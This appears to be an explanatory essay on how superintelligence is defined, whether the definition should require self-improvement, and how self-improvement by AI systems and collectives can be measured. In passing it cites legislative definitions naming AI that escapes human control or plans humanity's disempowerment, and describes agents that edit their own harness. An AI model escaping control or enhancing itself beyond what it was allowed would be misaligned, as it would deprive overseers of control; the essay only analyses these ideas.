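# Whether superintelligence requires self-improvement, and whether many AI systems together could count as one

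## What superintelligence, self-improvement and a collective are

Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, does not qualify because it excels in only one domain (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical human on most cognitive tasks, falls well below superintelligence. Writers disagree about which humans a superintelligence must exceed, with answers ranging from the best individual to a large organisation of experts. They also disagree, sometimes without noticing it, about whether such a system must be able to improve itself and whether many AI systems working together could be one.

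Some of the confusion about self-improvement comes from a 1965 paragraph that gives a definition and a prediction side by side.

### Good's machine and the explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition specifies a level of ability, but not how the machine came to exist, what it consists of, or whether it ever changes.

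In his next sentence, Good infers the explosion from this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses every human at every such activity could design better machines than humans can. Good thought there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. A reader can reject this conclusion and keep the definition. Elsewhere in the paper, Good treats the explosion as an effect, writing that the machine "will lead to" it. He also expected humans to build the first ultraintelligent machine, and ultraintelligent machines to design only the later ones.

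In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument more carefully. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed it, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each machine after that. This shows only that each machine could design a more intelligent one. For the sequence to actually occur, each machine must also do what it is capable of, a condition Chalmers adds and Good's paragraph omits. He calls anything that prevents this a defeater, such as a disaster, disinclination or active prevention. If a company owned an ultraintelligent machine and forbade it to work on AI, for example, the machine would still meet Good's definition, but no explosion would follow.

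The size of the steps matters too. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent more capable than the original machine, the second is 5 per cent more capable than the first, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine then improves on its designer, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more capable than the original.

Self-improvement occurs when a system's own work produces a lasting gain in its ability or its successor's. It is recursive when each gain makes the next one easier or faster to obtain. The halving series is self-improvement but not recursive, and an explosion requires recursive self-improvement.

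A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives human history as an example of self-improvement that is not recursive, because people pass down knowledge and infrastructure but still think with the brains of fifty thousand years ago. The example seems less clear-cut than that, since writing and printing surely made later discoveries easier. Whether the improvement counts as recursive depends largely on whether the system is the brain alone or the brain with its libraries. The same question arises for AI models that keep notes but never change.

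### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

Most later writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counts social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. Like Good's, this definition is based on level of ability and does not require self-improvement. In *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch's interview with Bostrom about a later book, the working definition is likewise an intellect that "greatly exceeds" humans in cognition.

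Bostrom deliberately left open what a superintelligence runs on. It could be a digital computer, cultured brain tissue or "an ensemble of networked computers". He excluded companies and the scientific community, although they can do things that no individual can, because they are not intellects and because in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. That example probably does not apply to a network of AI systems, which could answer immediately through one of its members. It is harder to say whether such a network is an intellect.

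In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms that a superintelligence could take.

- A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. An example would be an accountant's mind that gets through a year of bookkeeping in an hour.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a short wiki entry, gives Bostrom's condition: their overall performance "across many very general domains" must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system. An example would be a million engineer-level minds that together redesign a continent's industry in a month.
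- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, as EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* has it, "qualitatively much more intelligent". An example would be a mind that finds proofs no human could follow, however long she had.

The words "any current cognitive system" set a high bar for the collective form. On a natural reading, they include today's corporations and research fields, so a group of AIs would have to outperform those as well as any individual genius.

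*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, compares the ways of being more intelligent to the ways of being a better baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. It also illustrates the difference between speed and numbers. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one would. The three forms of superintelligence differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, which is what each can do as it stands. He argued that their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually build the others. For instance, a very fast mind of ordinary quality would have time to do the research needed to build a mind of higher quality. In Bostrom's scheme, self-improvement is therefore something that any of the three might go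 on to do.

Chalmers would not accept speed on this list, because he treats speed and intelligence as independent. On his usage, a human-level mind running at a thousand times human speed would be remarkable but not a superintelligence.

### From model to collective

Research, a feature of Anthropic's AI assistant Claude, illustrates the remaining terms. The 2025 version used two different models to produce one answer. One of Anthropic's example requests is for the names of all the board members across a group of companies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent analyses the request, works out a strategy and launches several sub-agents that search at the same time. Another sub-agent handles citations, and a memory module helps combine the results into a report.

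A model is a trained network, including its weights, the numbers set by training. The 2025 version of Research used one model, Claude Opus 4, to lead and another, Claude Sonnet 4, to search. An instance is one running copy of a model. If the lead launches five searchers, five instances of Sonnet 4 run with the same weights but read different material. According to Anthropic's description, which Willison quotes, each sub-agent has its own context window, the text an instance can take into account at one time. A searcher reading about one company therefore cannot use what another searcher has found unless that finding is passed to it.

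An agent is an instance that takes actions towards a goal, usually with tools and a memory. A model becomes an agent through its harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory, context and further calls to models. In Research, the harness runs the searches, starts the sub-agents and passes their findings back. The harness can have a large effect on performance. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* gives the formula practitioners use, agent equals model plus harness, and adds that two products built on the same model "can feel completely different" because their harnesses differ. Anthropic's engineering guidance on tests likewise treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model together. A score reported for a model is therefore incomplete unless the harness is also identified.

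A collective is a group of agents that affect each other's work on a task. The agents may come from one model or from many. Research is a collective, and it is also a multi-model system because it combines the work of different trained models. A thousand instances of Claude chatting with a thousand strangers are not a collective, because nothing one instance does affects the others.

A frozen system is one whose weights and code do not change while it is in use. Genewein and colleagues say that large models, as currently trained, have frozen parameters (another word for weights). Such a model does not learn from a user's request the way a person would, though the memory around it can still store new information.

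### Three questions, three answers

With these terms in hand, "does superintelligence require self-improvement?" turns out to be two questions, and a third tends to travel with them.

1. Does self-improvement belong to the meaning of superintelligence?
2. Does an AI system have to go through self-improvement to become superintelligent?
3. Must the thing under assessment be a single model?

An engineer could accept Good's definition as it stands and still believe that superintelligence can only be reached through self-improvement. She would take superintelligence to be a level of ability, so self-improvement would not be part of its meaning. But she might also believe that human researchers will never manage the last stretch of the design work, and that only AI systems that improve AI will. These views are consistent, just as being on the Moon does not by definition involve having travelled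 by rocket, although nobody has got there in any other way. She could also consistently hold that superintelligence does not have to be a single model, and not care whether the result is one model or a thousand.

One can also hold the opposite pair of views, that a superintelligence must by definition be *able* to improve itself, but that self-improvement is not the only way to create one. Human engineers might build a machine with that ability, and it would qualify when first switched on, before it had improved itself.

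Authors also combine the answers in different ways. Chalmers defines superintelligence by level alone, as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, but his argument for expecting it relies on machines that design machines. Genewein and colleagues also define it by level, but they treat recursive improvement as one of four possible pathways and allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances.

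An assessor who confuses what superintelligence is with how it arises or what form it takes will make predictable mistakes. If she treats self-improvement as part of the definition rather than as a common route to superintelligence, she will overlook a system of enormous ability because it never changes. She will also test one copy of a model and miss what ten thousand copies do together if she assumes that a superintelligence must be a single model.

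### Ten thousand copies of one expert

Suppose a company trains a model that works at the level of a human expert in most fields, and then never changes its weights again. It runs 10,000 instances of this model, each at ten times human speed. All of them can read from and write to a shared file store. One instance divides up each job, hands out the parts and assembles the results.

Leaving aside the planner's time, this collective does the work of 100,000 human experts on a job that divides perfectly. Most real jobs divide only partly, so the gain is smaller. When every step depends on the one before, the collective is no better than one instance. It takes 30 days to do work that would take a human expert 300, and adding more copies would not shorten that time.

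In Bostrom's terms, the collective has some advantage in speed and a large one in numbers, but no obvious one in quality. Even a single copy is hard to classify. Genewein and colleagues think that a system that performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would "arguably" be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and superintelligence as they define it. They point out that running more copies does not make the individual model more intelligent, though the organisation the copies form may be much more intelligent.

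Anyone judging whether a collective of AI systems is a superintelligence must make several decisions, and the order matters because an early decision can make later ones unnecessary.

1. Whether the definition should require self-improvement. If it should, and if only a change in the weights counts, the collective fails at once, whatever it can do.
2. What counts as self-improvement, and how to measure it. The weights stay as they are, but the file store fills with notes and working methods, and next year's work may be better for them.
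3. Whether a system could reach the required level without improving itself. Someone who thinks this impossible will suspect an error in the test when the collective scores very high.
4. What the 10,000 copies can do together that one copy could not do alone, even with plenty of time.
5. Whether they are one system or 10,000. A verdict on "the system" needs a system to be about.
6. Whether the coordination adds anything. The check is an equal-budget comparison, in which the collective and a single agent may spend the same money, time or tokens (the small pieces of text in which developers count a model's work).
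7. Which humans the collective has to beat, and on which tasks. A collective that outdoes any single expert may still lose to a well-run organisation of 50,000 of them.

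## Whether the definition should require self-improvement

Good and Bostrom defined superintelligence by what a machine can do. An assessor who follows them needs a set of tasks and some humans to compare the machine with. Other definitions also require that the machine improve itself, be capable of altering itself, or be able to learn work it has never done. An assessor who uses one of these definitions must also watch the system over time or examine how it works. Under these definitions, a system could beat every human at every task and still not qualify.

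### Performance alone

The most exact definition by performance is a formula in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It is based on the informal idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter settled on this wording after surveying some 70 earlier definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

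In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but different environments reward different things, so the same agent can face a chess game, a maze or a logic puzzle. Its score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

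- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally it is a function that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$. The total can never exceed 1, so no single environment can swamp the others.
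- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes it informally as the sum of the agent's performance in all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

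An agent that learns during a task will usually score higher than one that does not. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, a player who always guesses one is right 18 per cent of the time, while a player who counts the results and switches to guessing two is right 81 per cent of the time after switching. The counting player learns about the coins, but it can follow the same rule throughout, guessing whatever number has come up most often.

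The speed of learning also matters. In another of their examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the explorer has 36 and the other agent has about 90. The explorer catches up only after 640 rounds. Which agent is better depends on how much early reward is worth, which Legg and Hutter leave to the environment. Each environment has a limited total reward, and how that reward is spread over time determines how much an agent loses by learning slowly.

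The formula does not depend on whether the agent rewrites itself. Legg and Hutter place no condition on how $\pi$ produces its actions, and even allow for a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. A program that edits its own code in response to what it observes is still, from outside, a single function from histories to actions. It gets the same score as a program that never changes but would take the same actions after the same histories. Self-modification can raise an agent's score only by earning it more reward. Learning has no separate term in the formula either. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter call the ability to learn "implicit" in their definition, because an agent needs it to succeed in many environments.

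This score is incomputable, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes it as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The score also measures intelligence on a continuous scale, with no point at which superintelligence begins. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use it as a basis for discussion rather than as a test. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest.

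AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly, has the highest possible score by construction, but it has to learn about its environment from experience. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, Genewein and colleagues think its proper counterpart is a model's architecture together with its training algorithm. They warn that a trained model should be compared only with a version of AIXI that has received the same training data. An ordinary benchmark result reflects both what a model learned in training and what it works out during the test, so anyone who wants to assess learning has to separate the two.

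### Performance plus self-improvement

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) makes self-improvement part of its definition of superintelligence. Its scale runs from AAI-0 (fixed office automation) through AAI-4 (full AGI) to AAI-5 (superintelligence).

Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, such as planning, memory and coordination, and combines the scores into an index using a weighted geometric mean. This multiplies the scores together, so a zero on any axis makes the index zero. One axis, Self-Revision, measures the gains from changes the system makes to itself. In the paper's example, an agent adds a new indexer and its score on held-back tasks rises from 0.78 to 0.84. An unchanged copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period, so only 0.04 of the gain counts. If the agent did about nine-tenths of the work of proposing, making and checking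 the change, it is credited with 0.036.

To reach AAI-5, a system must meet all of these conditions on the same set of tests:

- It beats teams of human experts, or the best existing automated systems, in every family of tasks by a statistically reliable margin, for example two standard errors.
- Its rate of improvement per unit of resources does not fall in at least 80 per cent of the families, and falls only slightly in the rest.
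- It scores at least 0.9 for coordination and for the accuracy of its probability estimates, and also for physical action if it is a robot.
- It scores at least 0.9 for the amount of good work it does per dollar.
- It keeps adding tools and revising itself at a high rate, and the gains disappear when testers remove the changes.
- Its index is two large steps above the level it had at AAI-4.

A frozen system would meet the condition on the rate of improvement, because its rate stays at zero and so never falls. Chojecki probably does not intend this, since the accompanying text requires "sustained positive curvature". The system would fail anyway, because it adds no tools and makes no revisions, and its Self-Revision score of zero reduces its index to zero.

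Chojecki includes improvement conditions because a system might otherwise qualify by fitting one fixed set of tests. That danger is real, but testers can also guard against it by writing tasks that the system has never seen. Under the improvement conditions, a system that already solves almost everything in the tests could fail because it has little left to gain, while a less capable system that is still improving would pass.

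The performance half of the definition is weaker than it looks, because even a small lead over the experts can be reliable. Suppose a family contains 10,000 tasks and the difference between the system's score and the experts' score has a standard deviation of 0.1 across tasks. The standard error is then 0.001, so a lead of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough to count as reliable. The required jump in the index should be a stricter test, but each axis is capped at 1, which a system scores when it reaches a preset target. If testers set that target at the level of an expert team, the index cannot measure how far a system surpasses the experts.

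Chojecki also proves that an AAI-3 system, which Chojecki calls a "baby AGI", will reach AAI-5 using finite resources. The proof assumes that the system's score on every axis, and its margin over experts in every family, keeps rising at some minimum rate until it passes the threshold, which comes close to assuming the result. The paper's experiments are synthetic, so they give little reason to think the thresholds would identify the right systems in practice.

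### Self-modification in a Senate bill

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, set a milder condition in their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics. It can operate autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". And a machine or program that uses it could "potentially exhibit the capacity to independently modify or enhance its own functions", and might plausibly escape human control as a result.

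This wording doesn't require a system to actually improve itself. The system only needs the potential to do so, or to be one that someone could easily give that capacity. For example, if a company locks the weights of a model that is an excellent AI engineer, the model might well still qualify, because the company could presumably unlock them.

The standard of performance, however, is low. Most writers would use "AGI" for a system that merely matches humans across most tasks. The sponsors seem to have been thinking more of loss of control than of extreme ability. A legislature could reasonably worry about a human-level system that can rewrite itself, but "superintelligence" is a confusing name for one.

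The bill's duties would fall on developers of any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the system meets the definition of superintelligence. These developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and anyone who deployed such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The definition matters because the Secretary of Energy would have to use the programme's results to assess how close systems are to superintelligence and propose options for preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalisation.

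The bill had not become law by mid-September 2026. Its sponsors introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no floor debate. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. The Speaker of the House had signalled that the chamber would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections.

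Sanders and Casar's later proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has no self-modification condition. It defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition sets the scope of a ban on development and deployment, so its wording matters much more. A very capable system that could not easily be made able to modify itself would fall outside Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, but this bill would prohibit it. Sanders and Casar announced their plans on 3 September 2026 and had not formally introduced the bill by 16 September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

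### The ability to learn any job

Some people would centre the definition on learning, which is a more familiar way for a mind to change than self-modification and a less technical requirement. This view is associated with Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, left in 2024 and then founded the company Safe Superintelligence. He set out his plans in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 25 November 2025 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

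According to Marketing AI Institute's summary of the conversation, Sutskever wants a model that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how. A company would deploy it much as it takes on a new employee, and the model would learn on the job, improve and eventually surpass humans. One chapter of Patel's transcript is titled "SSI's model will learn from deployment" (SSI is Sutskever's company).

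Psychologists had a similar idea long before. Legg and Hutter quote H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and use it to ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster, but the adult can do more and makes fewer mistakes. They conclude that the answer depends on the time scale. Someone who solves a hard problem immediately may be drawing on experience, and someone who solves it with unlimited time may only have tried a huge number of possibilities. They therefore equate intelligence with learning as quickly as the problem allows.

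The phrase "can learn any job" covers breadth, but it doesn't specify how fast the system must learn or how good it must become. A model that needed forty years to become a surgeon could satisfy it, and so could a model that became an average surgeon in a month and never got any better. If the definition also requires the system to learn much faster than people and end up much better than them, it is close to defining superintelligence by performance on a long test. Genewein and colleagues make a similar suggestion, which is to score a learning algorithm on its cumulative results over a lifetime.

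A model that keeps what it learns at work improves itself, because it makes a lasting gain by its own efforts, even if it does no AI research and never changes its own code. With many copies, the gains could add up quickly. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical AI instances can share raw learning signals, such as the averaged adjustments to their weights. People in different professions have no comparable way to pool what they learn. If a thousand copies each learned a different job and shared the results in this way, every copy might come to know all thousand jobs.

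### A frozen system that outperforms every organisation

On Chojecki's scale, a system whose weights and code never change, and which makes no other lasting revisions, would have an index of zero even if it outperformed every human organisation at whatever that organisation does. It could design better drugs than any pharmaceutical company and write better software than any software firm, and its index would still be the same as that of a script that copies figures from one spreadsheet to another.

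This result counts strongly against requiring self-improvement. People want to know whether a system is superintelligent because of what it could do for them or to them, and this system could do all of it. It would also be better at AI research than any existing laboratory, so it could presumably design a better successor if its owners allowed it. If the definition required actual self-improvement, the owners could make a superintelligence stop counting as one by forbidding it to improve itself, even though it would keep all its abilities.

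Requiring only the capacity to self-improve avoids that absurdity, but it adds almost nothing to a definition of superintelligence. A system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks will almost certainly exceed them at improving AI systems, including copies of itself. The requirement matters mainly for systems near human level, some of which may be good at AI engineering while others are not.

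A defender of the requirement could object that the frozen system will not stay ahead. Laws change, new diseases appear and competitors learn how it behaves. Human organisations adapt to such changes and might overtake it after some years. Legg and Hutter illustrate the danger with chess. If someone changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until people had reworked it.

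Deep Blue, however, could not learn the new rules by reading them, whereas a frozen language model can apply a new law given in its input straight away, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Legg and Hutter's agent works in much the same way, as a fixed function whose input is a growing history. It is uncertain how much a real system could learn this way. Models can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, and Genewein and colleagues list continual learning and very long tasks among the weaknesses of today's models. New facts are probably easier to supply than new skills. A model can learn from a page of text that a regulator has withdrawn a drug, but it is less clear that it could learn a kind of reasoning absent from its training, however much text it was given.

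People could also retrain the system. A company might release a new version every six months, trained by its engineers on recent material. That would keep the system's knowledge current without self-improvement, since humans would do the work. But each version would be a different frozen system, and an assessor's verdict would cover only the version she had tested. If the engineers handed most of the retraining to the system itself, it would be less clear that no self-improvement was involved.

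Even if neither remedy worked, the objection would show only that the system's superintelligence might not last. A chess champion who stops studying will eventually lose the title, but she is still the champion until then. An assessor can date her verdict to allow for this. She can also choose tasks that are new to the system and long enough for conditions to change during them. A system that beats the best organisations on five-year projects must already be able to cope with five years of change.

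With tests like these, performance seems the better basis for the definition. The assessor should still record whether the system improves itself, since a self-improving system may behave differently a month after she tests it. But that is a reason to test it again, not to deny that a frozen system is superintelligent.

### Classifying three systems

The definitions differ most clearly on borderline cases. One is the collective of 10,000 frozen, expert-level copies. Another is a program that rewrites its own code every night and gets steadily better at scheduling deliveries, but is worse than a schoolchild at most other things. A third is a model that starts with no professional skills but could surpass the best human in any job after a month of practice.

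The collective is the hardest case to classify. Chojecki lists memory writes among the changes that can count as revisions, so the collective might score above zero on Self-Revision for writing notes to its file store, even though its weights never change. A single copy might meet the Senate bill's definition because it already matches humans in most fields, and giving it tools to edit the software around it seems an easy modification.

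| Definition | 10,000 frozen expert copies | Weak self-improver | Fast learner on its first day | What the definition wrongly includes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance alone | Depends on what the copies achieve together and which humans they must beat | No | No on short tasks, possibly yes on tasks that leave time to learn | With short tasks, leaves out the fast learner. With familiar tasks, includes a system that cannot cope with anything new |
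| Chojecki's AAI-5 | No, unless stored notes bring measured gains and the copies meet every other condition | No | No | Leaves out a frozen system that beats every organisation. May include a system with only a slim lead over experts |
| U.S. Senate bill | Probably yes | No | No, unless training it counts as an easy modification | Includes a human-level system that can alter itself. Leaves out a far more capable one that cannot |
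| Ability to learn any job | Only if the copies can learn jobs that their training did not cover | No | Yes | Leaves out a system that already does every existing job superbly but could not learn a new one. Without a time limit and a required standard, includes slow or mediocre learners |

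## What counts as self-improvement and how to measure it

An assessor needs to know whether a system is improving itself to decide how soon to retest it. New weights are only one sign of self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe three mechanisms by which AI could improve AI and compare them with three processes that made humans more capable: genetic evolution, culture and the division of labour.

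### Better code and designs

In the narrowest mechanism, AI systems write better code or designs for AI systems, including training algorithms, chips and the software around a model. This corresponds to genetic evolution, except that an AI system can change its code much faster than a species can change its genes.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Genewein and colleagues credit it with faster matrix-multiplication algorithms and improved chip circuits. Neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, so a faster method could make the next model cheaper to train.

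The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies this kind of search to itself. It is a coding agent that edits its own harness, tests each new version on programming problems, and keeps an archive of versions from which it builds later ones. The underlying language model's weights never change, but the code does, so the system is not frozen. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely available for practical software, so the Darwin version relies on test results instead.

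Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a measured gain of this type. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs speed up far less.

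Some gains of this kind also have a low ceiling. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double in speed.

### Better data and stored knowledge

An AI system can also produce something that saves effort later, such as a proof, a software tool or a page of notes. This is the counterpart of human culture. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, shows how far the mechanism can go when the conditions are right:

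1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. At first these are little better than random.
2. A search procedure uses the network's output to decide which continuations to explore, and then picks a move. Because it has looked ahead, its choice is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. AlphaZero plays complete games against itself in this way, recording the positions, the moves that the search preferred and the eventual winner.
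4. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its first guesses come closer to the search's preferences and to the actual results.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produces better games to learn from.

AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by repeating this loop. Training kept changing its weights but not its architecture or learning method, so Genewein and colleagues classify it under data rather than code.

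AlphaZero had a great advantage because the rules of a game determine who won. No such rule can immediately score a theory of ageing or a plan for a new hospital. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. Models trained naively on their own output tend to stop improving and may get worse. Using more compute to search the output and select the best of it may help, but that still requires a way to judge which output is best.

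A frozen model cannot carry out the fourth step, but it can write notes and read them later, which Genewein and colleagues count as data-driven improvement. This makes the model with its notes better without improving the model itself, so an assessor has to specify which of the two she is assessing.

### Better division of labour

In the third mechanism, agents specialise and so need fewer resources for the same work. They then use the freed resources to add more agents or to specialise more narrowly. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, even with access to every scientific text.

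Suppose the 10,000 frozen copies review 10,000 drug-trial reports a day, with each copy handling one whole report. The planner then assigns the statistics to one group and the side effects to another, and the same work needs only 9,000 copies. The 1,000 spare copies build tools for the specialists, and a month later 8,000 copies are enough. The collective now has enough spare copies to form a group that only looks for fabricated data, which it couldn't do before. If each round of savings makes the next one larger or quicker, this is recursive self-improvement. If the planner had left the first 1,000 copies idle, the collective would have made a single gain from reorganising and then stopped improving.

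It is unclear how much this mechanism will matter for AI. Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation in today's collectives is often superficial, such as a different prompt for the same general model, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. With identical copies, the effect of dividing labour is also hard to separate from the effect of stored knowledge. Any copy can become the statistics specialist by reading the statistics notes, so the notes might explain most of the gain. Dividing the work would still help if the notes for all the specialisms together were too long for one copy to use at once.

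### How a group can improve when its members cannot

Suppose an assessor removes one copy from the collective after a year and cuts off its access to the file store. The copy performs exactly as it did on its first day. If she replaces it with a new copy, the collective performs almost as well as before. The improvement is in the files, the tools and the way the planner assigns work, so she would miss it if she tested copies individually.

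A group can also improve itself *recursively* even when none of its members can. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In its model, organisations that share their improvements can together sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone.

In a simplified example with two laboratories, each improvement at a laboratory working alone leads on average to 0.6 further improvements of the same size. That laboratory gets 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … improvements, a total that levels off at 2.5. If the two laboratories share everything, and each improvement is equally useful to both, one improvement leads to 0.6 more at each laboratory, or 1.2 in all, so each round is larger than the last.

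This only works if the laboratories find different things. If both would make the same discovery next, the total falls back towards 0.6. Ten thousand copies of one model may well have this problem, since they are likely to have many of the same ideas.

### Four checks

A rising score alone does not show that a system has improved itself. For example, the 10,000 copies might spend a year writing software for hospitals, and the share of their projects that pass inspection might rise from 50 to 62 per cent. An assessor could make four checks.

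1. **Name what changed.** The weights did not. The file store grew, the planner rewrote its working instructions, and the company's engineers installed a better search tool. The assessor keeps the budget the same throughout, because extra copies or longer running times could raise the score without any improvement in the system.
2. **Check that the change lasts.** She starts new copies, gives them the file store, and sets them projects for hospitals that the collective has never served. They pass 60 per cent. The other 2 points came from familiarity with existing customers. Had the whole gain vanished when the copies restarted, it would only have been something they had picked up in context.
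3. **Ask who caused it.** She puts the old search tool back and the pass rate falls to 56 per cent, so the engineers were responsible for 4 points. When she also removes the new notes and instructions, it returns to 50. The copies wrote those, so they were responsible for 6.
4. **Estimate progress with the system's contribution removed.** If the copies had not written any notes, the company would have asked its staff to write some. With the old search tool and the staff's notes, the collective passes 53 per cent. The copies' work therefore left the company 3 points ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

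The 6 points are self-improvement, and the 3 points measure how much it accelerated progress. To test whether the process is recursive, the assessor has to repeat the exercise and check whether comparable gains take less time or work than before.

In real research, it is harder to separate the AI's contribution from the humans'. Anthropic describes an experiment in which agents powered by Claude worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents deserve much of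 the credit, but not all. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which makes it a weak case on the second check.

The fourth check is the hardest for a whole laboratory, because nobody can rerun the year without AI. The best substitute would be a randomised trial in which some teams get the newest model and others keep the previous one. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to run such trials to measure the benefit of extra capability. Without them, people mostly ask researchers how much faster they think AI makes them.

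### From a faster part to a faster whole

Even an accurate measurement of how much AI speeds up one task can be misleading about research as a whole. If AI speeds up only part of the work, the overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

where $p$ is the share of working time that those tasks took before AI, and $s$ is how many times faster they have become. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing.

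If a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 40 days of that work five times faster, those 40 days become 8 and the other 60 stay the same. The project then takes 68 days, which is about 1.47 times faster. Even if the 40 days shrank to nothing, the project would still take 60 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 1.67 times. To double the pace of research, AI has to speed up more than half of the original work. With a fivefold speed-up, it would have to cover 62.5 per cent.

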